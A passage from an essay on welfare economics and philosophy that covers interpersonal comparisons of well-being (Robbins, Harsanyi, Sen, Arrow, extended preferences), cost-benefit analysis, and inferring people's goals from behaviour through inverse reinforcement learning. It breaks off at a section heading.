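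The argument works well against the beating. Suppose a city of 100,000 people adopts a rule that allows beatings whenever the onlookers would gain more than the victim loses. If the fear of being next lowers each resident's welfare by 0.01 a year, the total loss is 1,000, and the city would need more than 20 beatings a year, each with a net gain of 50, to outweigh it. Officials cannot avoid this loss by keeping the rule secret, because Harsanyi requires them to evaluate a rule as if everybody knew about it.

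This protection is neutral, since it depends only on how people feel and behave, but for the same reason it can fail when the facts are different. If the law allowed beatings only of a despised minority of 2,000 people, the other 98,000 would have nothing to fear. Even if fear reduced the welfare of each member of the minority by ten times as much, 0.1 a year, the total loss would be 200, and five beatings a year would outweigh it. A rule utilitarian can answer that governments that persecute one minority rarely stop there, and that officials who may hurt people for the public's enjoyment will often miscalculate the gains and losses. Both answers are plausible, and they are probably the best reasons a strict welfarist has for a flat ban, though a rights theorist will say that the ban shouldn't depend on them.

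Even the original sum assumes that the onlookers' 0.1 and the victim's 50 are on the same scale. If each onlooker's gain were worth 0.04 on the victim's scale, their total would be 40, and the sum would not favor the beating even with no preferences filtered out.

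## Can one person's well-being be compared with another's?

A welfarist has to compare two people's well-being to say whether an onlooker's gain is worth 0.1 or 0.04 on the victim's scale. The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* that no scientific finding could settle such a question.

Robbins was criticizing a popular argument for taxing the rich. According to this argument, a person values an extra pound less as her income rises, so a pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Moving a pound from the rich person to the poor one therefore raises total utility, provided production doesn't suffer. Robbins objected that the argument goes from comparing one person's valuations at two incomes to comparing the valuations of two different people.

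If you and I disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, we can ask him or watch what he does. But if we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking them won't help, because each may claim to get more, and a blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction. Robbins concluded that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people." If a man claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste, we could call this hateful but couldn't prove it false.

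Robbins still wanted governments to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction. He thought this assumption was convenient and that societies without it were unstable, but he denied that it was a scientific fact. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins 1997), a reprint of a 1938 comment, he called the practical implications of his dispute with Roy Harrod "very slender".

Robbins was right that the argument for taxing the rich needs an extra premise, but that premise may not be a value judgement. In *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, Mongin (2008) finds two arguments in the *Essay* for keeping ethics out of economics: Max Weber's view that science is a neutral instrument, and David Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is". Mongin thinks neither supports a conclusion that strong. "This patient is in more pain than that one" describes what two people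 feel, and doesn't by itself imply that anyone ought to help either of them.

Such a claim can be knowable even if it is difficult to check. If two patients have the same injury, similar nervous systems and the same reactions, the simplest explanation is that they feel similar pain. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, treat some comparisons as data that any theory of well-being must explain, such as that the two of them are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was, and that a donor who gives $5 for mosquito nets loses less than a child gains from protection against malaria. But accepting these comparisons doesn't give a welfarist numbers to add up.

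### Utility from gambles

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get such numbers for one person. Suppose a council can close Ana's street to traffic, run a bus along it or turn it into a main road. Ana likes the quiet street best and the main road least, so an economist sets these at 10 and 0. He then offers her a choice between the bus for certain and a gamble that gives her the quiet street with probability p and the main road otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.4, then

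u(bus) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

This works if Ana's preferences meet three conditions. Her ranking must cover all the gambles and contain no cycles. If she prefers one option to a second and the second to a third, some gamble that yields either the first or the third must be as good to her as the second. And if she prefers one gamble to another, she must still prefer it when the economist mixes the same third prospect into both in the same proportion. She then always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

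The economist could have chosen other numbers for the two ends. If u represents Ana's preferences, so does

u* = au + b, where a is positive

With a = 2 and b = 5, the quiet street becomes 25, the bus 13 and the main road 5, and the gamble still matches the bus, since 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 5 = 13. Squaring the original numbers wouldn't work, because the gamble would average 40 and the bus would be 16, although Ana is indifferent between them. So her choices fix how large one gap is relative to another, but not the zero or the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

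Bob, who lives on the same street, would like the bus. His utilities are 6 for the bus, 2 for the quiet street and 0 for the main road.

| | Quiet street (X) | Bus (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 |
| Bob | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |
| Bob, with his numbers doubled | 4 | 12 |
| New total | 14 | 16 |

The doubled numbers represent the same preferences, including Bob's preferences between gambles. But the council would close the street if it used the original numbers and run the bus if it used the doubled ones. The same problem arises when survey respondents stretch the scale.

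### What each rule needs to compare

In 1970, Sen classified comparisons of well-being by which changes to the numbers leave the real information the same. Comparing levels means judging whether, with the bus, Ana is better off than Bob, while comparing differences means judging whether Ana would gain more from the quiet street than Bob would lose. We can make either comparison without the other.

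| What is comparable | Changes to the numbers that make no difference | Example of a rule this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Levels only | Any change that keeps everyone's numbers in the same overall order | Maximin, which favours the outcome with the best-off worst-off person |
| Differences only | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive amount and adding a separate constant for each person | The utilitarian sum |
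| Both | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive amount and adding the same constant for everyone | Either of these |
| Neither | A separate order-preserving change for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions |

On the original numbers, maximin favours the bus, because the worst-off person would be at 4 rather than 2. If we add 3 to both of Bob's numbers, maximin favours the quiet street, because the worst-off person would be at 5 rather than 4. The sum still favours the quiet street, now by 15 to 13, because both totals rise by 3.

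The sum is sensitive to other changes, including some that leave all four numbers in the same order. If we relabel Ana's 10 as 7, maximin still picks the bus, but the sum, which favoured the quiet street by 12 to 10, now favours the bus by 10 to 9.

Shavell's rule of adding square roots also requires a common zero. It ranks two people at 64 each above one at 0 and one at 200, by 16 to 14.1. If everyone's number rises by 100, the unequal outcome ranks higher, by 27.3 to 25.6. A welfarist who gives priority to the badly off in this way must therefore say what life at zero is like.

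The case where neither levels nor differences are comparable is the subject of a famous theorem by Kenneth Arrow. With at least three options, one might want a rule that does all of the following:

- It works whatever people's preferences are.
- It ranks all the options without cycles.
- It ranks x above y whenever everyone prefers x.
- It ranks x and y only by how people rank those two options.
- It doesn't make any one person a dictator whose strict preferences always prevail.

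Arrow proved that no rule can do all of this. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. If one voter ranks three options x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

Sen showed that utilities derived from gambles don't help if they can't be compared between people. When a rule that meets Arrow's fourth condition ranks the quiet street against the bus, the only utilities of Ana's it can use are 10 and 4. But the right a and b turn those numbers into 100 and 99, or into 100 and 1, without changing her preferences. The size of the gap between her two numbers means nothing until we compare it with another gap, either between her numbers for other options or between Bob's numbers. The fourth condition rules out the first comparison, and Robbins denied that an economist could make the second as a matter of science.

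### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi argued that anyone who thinks consistently about risk should add up people's utilities. His aggregation theorem, as Greaves states it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, assumes that each individual's ranking of gambles and the overall ranking both obey expected utility theory. It also assumes that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone.

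Under these assumptions, two gambles that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall, so overall value can depend only on the individuals' utilities. Individual and overall expected utility are both averages weighted by probability, so overall expected utility must be a sum of individual expected utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

The theorem doesn't supply the weights. If Ana's weight is 1 and Bob's is w, the quiet street scores 10 + 2w and the bus 4 + 6w, so the bus ranks higher when w is more than 1.5. Doubling Bob's numbers and halving his weight leaves the ranking unchanged. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore calls such rules "weighted utilitarian". To choose the weights, we would already need to know how Ana's well-being compares with Bob's, which is what we were trying to find out.

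Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the overall ranking needn't obey expected utility theory. Suppose Ana and Bob need the same indivisible medicine equally badly. Giving it to Ana is exactly as good as tossing a coin for it under Harsanyi's sum, though the toss seems fairer. A strict welfarist can reply that the toss matters only if it affects how well someone's life goes, so the objection is more persuasive to people who already care about fairness.

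Sen's objection is harder for a welfarist to dismiss. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote his view that the aggregation theorem is "primarily a representation theorem". The theorem shows that the overall ranking can be written as a sum, but not that the sum is of well-being. A utilitarian adds up well-being, and utilities derived from gambles may measure something else. Suppose the bus gives Ana 3 units of well-being, on a scale where the main road gives her 0 and the quiet street 10. Because she dislikes risk, she may still be indifferent between the bus and a gamble with a 40% chance of the quiet street and a 60% chance of the main road. Her utility of 4 for the bus then reflects her caution as well as her well-being. If everyone is cautious in this way, adding their utilities is more like adding the square roots of their well-being than adding their well-being.

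In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark traces the objection back to the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is only ordinal. Ana's preferences put gambles in an order, and an economist could represent the same order by squaring each gamble's expected utility. The bus and the gamble would then both score 16, and every other gamble would keep its place in the order. Expected utilities are more convenient, but it takes a further argument to show that they are the right numbers for well-being.

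Greaves replies that the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup", since there may be no independent scale of well-being that Harsanyi missed. She argues that before decision theory, people used the word "well-being" without settling how to measure the size of a gain. Harsanyi proposed a measure and then asked whether utilitarianism, understood in those terms, was true.

This is a good reply if well-being is getting what one prefers, because preferences may provide no other scale. It is less convincing if well-being is pleasure, because a hedonist already has an idea of what it means for one pleasure to be twice as intense as another, and Ana's willingness to gamble could misrepresent how intense her pleasures are relative to each other. So the theorem alone assumes little about what is good for people, but treating its utilities as well-being assumes that choices under risk show how much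 things benefit them.

According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's critique without examining it further, while those working along utilitarian lines made little effort to answer it. The critique's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi's other theorem is about an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone. If she might be Ana or Bob, the quiet street is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 to her and the bus ½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 5. Rawls thought people in a similar position would use maximin instead, which favours the bus. But neither calculation makes sense unless the observer can compare being Ana on a quiet street with being Bob on a bus route.

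An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Each might also have a preference between being Makena, with her tastes, eating meat and being Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. Such a preference directly compares levels of well-being. If it also covers gambles, it can be used to compare differences in well-being.

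On Greaves and Lederman's account, Makena can have preferences about being Laurence even though she knows she can't be. They accept that it makes no sense for her to prefer a world in which Makena is Laurence. But she can rank pairs, each consisting of a possible world and a person in it, and no such pair requires one person to be another. She can do this while knowing who she is, because people can prefer things they know aren't the case. Someone who is ill can prefer to be well even when nothing can make them well, and it is good English to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus.

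Greaves and Lederman's main worry is that people's extended preferences differ. Harsanyi thought these differences would disappear if we described each life completely, including the causes of the person's tastes. Greaves and Lederman reply with an example from John Broome. Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values money. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes and upbringing than a banker with a banker's, and Neil would rather be the banker. They still disagree even though the descriptions include the causes of each person's tastes.

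Olga may even think that if she had a banker's tastes, it would be better not to satisfy them. Preferences like this can make it impossible to respect everyone's preferences. Suppose Makena and Laurence now both prefer meat for themselves, but each would choose fish if he or she were the other person.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makena | Being Laurence with fish | Being Makena with meat | Being Makena with fish | Being Laurence with meat |
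| Laurence | Being Makena with fish | Being Laurence with meat | Being Laurence with fish | Being Makena with meat |

A preference theorist says that Makena and Laurence are each better off with meat than with fish, because both prefer it. The theorist should also accept any comparison on which the two agree. They agree that Makena with fish is better off than Laurence with meat, and that Laurence with fish is better off than Makena with meat. Together, these comparisons form a cycle in which Makena with meat is better off than Makena with fish, who is better off than Laurence with meat, who is better off than Laurence with fish, who is better off than Makena with meat.

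One could block the cycle by requiring everyone's extended preferences about Makena's life to follow Makena's own. Harsanyi defended this as a matter of consumer sovereignty. But a person can respect Makena's right to order meat and still prefer to have fish if he were Makena. Ordinary standards of information and consistency don't rule out that preference.

A stricter standard would require rational people to prefer whichever life is better. If they disagree about which of two lives to prefer, then neither life can be better than the other. If even one rational person saw education as a curse, an educated life could not count as better than an otherwise identical life with less education. In a sizeable population, hardly any two people's lives would be comparable.

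The remaining option is to say that fully rational people would all agree. Greaves and Lederman find this circular, because a person then counts as rational only if her preferences match the facts about well-being, and those facts depend on what rational people prefer. They compare it to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with true mathematical beliefs.

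This seems a strong case against using extended preferences to define well-being. They might still be useful as evidence, since someone who has been both poor and comfortable knows something about both lives. But an official who trusts Olga's extended preferences and not Neil's is relying on a view about whether achievement or money is better for people, and would have to defend that view without appealing to preferences.

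### Giving everyone the same range

A simpler proposal is to set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, then add the scores. Nobody can gain influence by doubling their numbers, because the range stays the same. On the three original options, the quiet street gets 1 from Ana and 0.33 from Bob, for a total of 1.33. The bus gets 0.4 from Ana and 1 from Bob, so it wins with 1.4.

Now suppose the council adds a bus depot to the list. Ana dislikes it as much as the main road, but Bob hates it and would put it at −12 on his old scale. His range grows from 6 to 18, so his score for the quiet street rises to (2 + 12)/18 = 0.78. The quiet street now wins by 1.78 to 1.4, although nobody wants the depot or has changed their mind about the other options. This breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options must depend only on people's preferences between those two.

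The council could avoid this by setting the range over all the lives a person could lead, instead of over the options on its list. But then someone whose illness makes even her best possible life miserable scores 1 in that life, the same as a healthy person at his happiest. The method also gives less weight to the gains of a person capable of intense pain and joy than to those of someone who never feels much. Suppose the first person's possible lives run from −100 to 100 and the second's from −10 to 10. Relieving the first person's pain by 10 units counts as 10/200 = 0.05, while a gain of 2 units for the second counts as 2/20 = 0.1.

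So the method favours people for whom little is at stake. A defender could reply that the example assumes a common scale, which she denies we have. But it is hard to believe that a mild itch is as bad for one person as a crushing headache is for another just because each is the worst thing that person could feel.

It also favours people with modest ambitions. If the best life Bob can imagine includes a yacht and his neighbour wants only a bus service, the bus service will move Bob a smaller part of the way towards his best life than it moves his neighbour towards theirs.

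Greaves and Lederman mention a related approach that uses each option's position in a person's ranking. Every step up the list counts the same for everyone, so the result depends on how the council divides up the options. If the council adds two designs for the street, and Ana ranks them between the quiet street and the bus while Bob ranks them below both, the gap between the quiet street and the bus grows from one step to three for Ana but stays at one for Bob.

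Both methods give people something like an equal vote. This is an attractive way to settle disagreements, but it is a principle of fairness, and a welfarist who gives fairness no weight of its own has no reason to think that equal votes represent equal amounts of well-being.

### Units of pleasure

Hedonists can use a unit that doesn't depend on a list of options. If Edgeworth's barely detectable steps in pleasure are equally valuable no matter who feels them, we can add them up across people. But suppose Ana can detect 40 steps between heavy traffic and silence, and Bob only 10. Silence might benefit Ana four times as much, or she might just make finer distinctions. Testing how finely Robbins's high-caste man can distinguish between pleasures wouldn't show how much each step is worth either.

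Greaves and Lederman suggest that hedonists could use similarities between people's brain states to compare their well-being. This partly answers Robbins's objection about blood tests. If a certain brain pattern goes with reports of severe pain in thousands of people, finding it in someone new is good evidence that she is in severe pain too, even though measuring the brain isn't the same as measuring pleasure or pain. The evidence is weaker the less alike the people are, and it gives only a rough idea of how much worse one pain is than another.

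A hedonist can compare one person's well-being with another's because she already holds that pleasure is good for people and pain is bad. She isn't hiding that assumption if she has defended hedonism openly, but someone who rejects hedonism can't use her measure. By that measure, a poor and unhappy painter who is satisfied with her life would count as badly off, however strongly she preferred that life.

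Perhaps a desire theorist could instead treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people. Greaves and Lederman point out that we do say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. They think this idea deserves more attention, and it fits well with Heathwood's view that welfare depends on how much things attract us. The idea assumes only that equally strong desires matter equally, though we would still judge their strength largely by how people feel and behave.

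### Comparisons in policy analysis

The legal scholar Matthew Adler, whose 2012 book is subtitled *Beyond Cost-Benefit Analysis*, wants officials to compare people's well-being openly when they evaluate policies. He would estimate how well off each person would be under each policy, then apply a social welfare function that gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. This requires levels and differences of well-being that are comparable between people, and also a common zero if the function adds the square roots of each person's well-being.

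Adler compares different people's well-being using his own interpretation of extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman explain that, on his account, Makena's preferences rank the lives she herself might lead, but when she compares her life with Laurence's, she is judging who is better off. This avoids the puzzle about wanting to be someone else. It also means that preferences alone can't settle the comparison, since judging that Laurence is better off requires some idea of what makes a life good. An official can use such judgements, but she has to decide whose to trust when people disagree.

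Cost-benefit analysts try to avoid comparing people's well-being. Suppose Ana earns £60,000 a year and would pay £600 a year to have the quiet street instead of the bus. Bob earns £10,000 and would pay £300 a year to have the bus. The analysts would choose the quiet street because £600 is more than £300. The usual justification is that Ana could give Bob £400 a year and both would be better off than with the bus. If she does pay him, that is true, and nobody has to compare their well-being. But the test requires only that she could pay him, and in practice Bob usually gets neither the bus nor the money.

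Greaves and Lederman argue that this method smuggles in a comparison after all, because it treats an extra pound as worth the same to everyone, however rich they are. They call this assumption "highly implausible". A common alternative is to measure the well-being a person gets from income by its logarithm, so that losing 1% of income is equally bad for everyone. The £600 is 1% of Ana's income and the £300 is 3% of Bob's:

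Ana: ln(60,000) − ln(59,400) ≈ 0.010

Bob: ln(10,000) − ln(9,700) ≈ 0.030

On this measure, the bus does Bob about three times as much good as the quiet street does Ana, and Adler's extra weight for the worse off would favour Bob even more. The logarithm is also an assumption about people, which Robbins would say nobody can prove. But he would have to say the same of the much less plausible assumption that a pound is worth as much to Ana as to Bob.

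Defenders of cost-benefit analysis often reply that governments can help poor people more cheaply through taxes and benefits than by choosing less profitable projects. They would close the street, tax Ana and give Bob the money. This is sensible if the government actually makes the transfer. But to decide how much to take from Ana, the government has to judge how much the money matters to her and to Bob.

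## What can behaviour show about a person's welfare, to an economist or to a machine?

A government that wants to know how much Bob values money can look at how he spends it, but his behaviour may have several explanations. Suppose he walks two miles to work in the rain although a bus would take him there. He may like walking, wrongly believe that no bus runs so early, or mean to catch the bus every day and forget. A free bus pass is no use if he likes walking, but a timetable will help if he is misinformed, and a reminder will help if he forgets.

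Behaviour results from aims, beliefs and mistakes together, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Economists and computer scientists have both tried to infer what produced it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and find that researchers in the two fields developed much the same mathematics from different starting points.

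If we know people's aims, we can make predictions about policies that nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that economists can learn little from its history about what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated Danes' preferences from how they owned and traded cars, then simulated other taxes. According to the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions. But "better off" here means better off by the preferences the economists inferred, so the conclusion about welfare depends on how accurately they inferred them.

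### Ranking options by choice alone

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare by people's choices themselves, so they don't have to look for people's aims or separate them from mistakes. Like Fumagalli, they count x as better for someone than y if and only if she never chooses y when x is also available. But they don't need to assume that any preference lies behind a choice.

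They describe each choice by the options available and by what they call an ancillary condition. This is a feature of the situation, such as the order of a menu or which option is the default, that may affect what someone chooses but that a planner should ignore when judging her welfare.

Ana's answer about the promotion depended on how her employer described it. If the description is an ancillary condition, the rule ranks neither job above the other. If a higher salary led her to accept under every description, the rule would rank the promotion higher.

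Bernheim and Rangel suggest distinguishing ancillary conditions from features of an option by asking what changes when a planner chooses on a person's behalf. A red car is still red if the planner picks it, so colour is a feature of the option. The time at which the person chooses is an ancillary condition, because it no longer applies when the planner chooses for her. Suppose that in the morning she picks fruit for the evening, but when evening comes she picks cake. Some economists would trust the morning choice because she made it away from temptation. Others would trust the evening choice because only then could she fully appreciate the cake. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle this, so they leave fruit and cake unranked.

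Their rule never ranks options in a circle. If it ranked each of three options above the next and the last above the first, someone offered all three could never choose any of them, but she has to choose something. The woman who preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea might pick tea when offered all three. The rule then ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, but it doesn't rank tea against water because she has chosen each when the other was available. An economist can therefore recommend tea from the three without deciding which of her preferences to reverse.

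The rule also allows for doubt about what a choice means. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who buys strawberry jam whenever it is on offer with one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty flavours. She may be better off with nothing, or the number of flavours may have overwhelmed her.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice. An economist who wants more guidance must therefore disregard some choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, for example when a situation confuses or manipulates people, but she then needs a reason to trust the remaining choices. They warn that if she counted choices from every conceivable situation, inconsistencies might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide".

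This caution is reasonable, but the rule can give no answer when the right one is obvious. The amnesiac sometimes picks the toaster that shocks him and sometimes the other, so the rule doesn't rank them. It can also give a clear answer when it shouldn't. If someone misjudges a risk in the same way every time, her choices never reverse, and under the rule her mistaken choices count as evidence of what is good for her. Bernheim explains that the framework defines welfare in terms of choice, not well-being. A welfarist who wants to know how well people's lives are going therefore needs a further argument connecting choice to well-being.

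### From behaviour to rewards

Computer scientists often want a machine to pursue a person's aims in situations she has never faced, so a ranking of her past options isn't enough. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A designer supplies the reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. But designers often don't know what numbers to assign, because it is hard to say exactly what a robot should maximise when, for example, it scrambles an egg.

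Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function. In outline, it works like this:

1. The observer lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the chance that each action leads to each new state.
2. She records what the person does.
3. She considers candidate reward functions, written R(s, a), for taking action a in state s.
4. She assumes a rule that links reward to choice, for example that the person always takes the action that leads to the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less.
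5. She keeps the reward functions under which this rule predicts what the person did.

Suppose Bob now catches the bus. Walking to the stop in the rain has a reward of −1, and the ride has a reward of 3, which is discounted by 10% because it comes later. The total is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, so he takes the bus if cycling would give him a total of 1. The method can therefore treat the walk as a means to the ride, which an economist who looked only at single choices couldn't do.

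But a reward of 1.7 for the walk and 0 for the ride gives the same total. If those are Bob's rewards, he likes walking to the stop and doesn't care about the ride. The observer can find out which assignment of rewards is right by watching him during a bus strike, when he will go to the stop only if he likes the walk.

The method can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting function had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But a traveller's aims are probably much clearer than the aims behind a career.

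Other ambiguities remain no matter how many situations the observer sees. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. There are many, including one that assigns zero reward to everything. If nothing matters to Bob, every route to work is as good as any other, so whatever he does is optimal. In *Lecture6 IRL*, a set of university slides, Martin gives this as a reason for calling inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed.

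Martin also describes how to rule out the zero function by choosing the rewards that make the person's action beat the next best one by as much as possible. This assumes that people care a lot about whatever they choose, so someone who barely prefers one bus to another would seem to have a strong preference.

Researchers can also fix the numbers by convention, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that some questions don't need a convention because every reward function that fits the person's choices gives the same answer. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's approach, in which the analyst draws a conclusion only where all admissible interpretations agree.

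### Cake, salad and noise

People don't always choose the same thing, so researchers usually assume a noisy link between reward and choice. On the most common version, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss, the probability of an option rises with the exponential of its utility. For two options, this gives

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βD))

Here D is the utility of cake minus the utility of salad, and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing what she prefers. If she picks cake 73% of the time, βD must be 1, but different combinations of β and D give that product.

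| β | D | What she is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She slightly prefers cake and chooses fairly carefully |
| 0.1 | 10 | She strongly prefers cake and chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −1 | She prefers salad but tends to choose what she likes less |

The observer could not find out which row is right by watching more lunches, because all three predict 73%. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about whole sequences of actions. A person who acts more randomly than the observer assumes looks just like someone whose rewards are all scaled down, and the reverse is true of a person who acts less randomly.

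This matters little if the observer only wants to rank cake and salad for one person and β is positive, but it matters a lot if she wants to add up different people's gains. Suppose Ana chooses the quiet street over the bus 88% of the time, and Bob chooses the bus 73% of the time. If β is 1 for both, Ana's gain from the street is 2 and Bob's gain from the bus is 1. But if Bob is careless and his β is 0.1, his gain is 10. To compare their gains using these choices, the council would need to know how carefully each of them chooses, and it would still have to assume that a unit of utility means the same for both.

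Economists use the same formula but usually explain the noise differently. In the economic model, as Rawat and Rust describe it, a person always picks what is best for her at the time, given passing wants that the economist can't see. On this interpretation, she eats salad 27% of the time because on those days she prefers it.

The two interpretations can support opposite policies. Suppose β is 1, salad is worth 0 on average and cake is worth 1. If an official gives her cake every day, she gets 1 on average. If her occasional salads reflect passing wants, choosing for herself gives her

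ln(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 1.31

because she gets salad on the days when it suits her. But if the salads are mistakes, choosing for herself gives her only 0.73 × 1 = 0.73. So the official should leave her alone on the economists' interpretation and choose for her if the noise is error, although the record of her lunches is the same.

Random noise also can't represent mistakes that people make regularly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities among the ways people depart from the formula. If someone always forgets about a cheaper bus ticket, the formula implies that she prefers the more expensive one. To avoid this conclusion, the observer has to infer her errors along with her goals.

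### Why simplicity doesn't separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how hard it is to separate a person's goals from her errors. They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all her good reasoning and all her biases. A pair of p and R fits her if p(R) is what she does.

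Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour, because the observer can pair it with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever her rewards are. More data won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. This is worse than the problem with Bob's walk, which a bus strike could solve. Without a further assumption, whatever a machine does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

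Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. They compare the true planner and rewards with some absurd pairs.

| Planner | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Does what she does, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
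| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| The true planner, reversed so that it treats every reward as its opposite | The true rewards with every sign reversed |

In any correct split, running the planner on the rewards produces the person's behaviour, so no split can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The splits in the top three rows need only this description and a few more lines of code, so they are about as simple as a split can be. The split in the bottom row adds little more than two minus signs to the true one. An observer who relied on simplicity could therefore conclude that a woman who avoids pain wants to be in pain but plans so badly that she avoids it.

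The result depends on the programming language. Someone who already knew the true split could design a language that expresses it in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which short programs can express basic steps such as reversing a sign. They also sketch an argument that counting running time as well as program length wouldn't help. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex would rule out the top three rows, but it would allow mixtures of them that are just as absurd.

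They argue, but don't prove, that the true split is more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's errors would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects her less when she buys wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. These points make the claim plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if the true split were as simple as the absurd ones, simplicity would give the observer no reason to choose it over them.

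Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is". The comparison is a little misleading, because what Ana wants is a fact about her, even if her behaviour doesn't reveal it. In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is even stronger, and she decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. Her call fits both explanations, but if Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence.

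To do this, the observer has to know what the parts of the program stand for. If Alice is human, the observer would have to know what the relevant patterns in her brain represent, which nobody can observe directly. So evidence from inside a person could help, but it needs interpreting too.

### Where could the missing assumptions come from?

An observer might first study people in tasks where she already knows their goals. Suppose a chess player wants to win but regularly misses threats more than three moves away. The observer could assume that the player is equally short-sighted about savings, and correct for this when inferring what the player wants from them. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss work that learns a planner in this way. They call a related method, which starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a biased one, a promising first try.

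This is probably the best reply for tasks that resemble each other. It assumes that errors carry over from one task to the next, but people who plan badly at chess may plan well for retirement. It also assumes that the observer knows the person's goal. A mother who is letting her son win looks like a bad player to an observer who thinks she is trying to win.

Other researchers build particular biases into the model, such as a tendency to give too much weight to the present. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a list of biases may leave out something important. An observer could try to learn the biases from the data instead, but she must assume some limit on the kinds of error people make, or the absurd splits become possible again.

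Just asking people what they want seems much easier. If Bob says he forgot the bus, there is little reason to suppose that he loves walking in the rain. His answer is also behaviour, and he might say the same thing if he wanted to mislead the observer. But we rely every day on the modest assumption that people usually try to tell the truth about such things. Armstrong and Mindermann's more serious worry is that people's judgements of their own values change with details such as the order of the questions. That would be a problem when asking Ana about her career, but probably not when asking Bob why he walked in the rain.

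Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must already share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about what others want and when they are irrational. Hausman's platitudes about when people are good judges of their own welfare could play a similar role.

A welfarist who rejects objective goods can accept some assumptions of this kind. "People seldom aim at their own misery" is a claim about what people want, and it rules out the interpretation that the woman is trying to be in pain. But "nobody rational would count blades of grass" would rule out the grass-counter's real goal because an observer disapproved of it. If designers state their assumptions, other people can at least check which kind they are using.

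### When the model of the person is wrong

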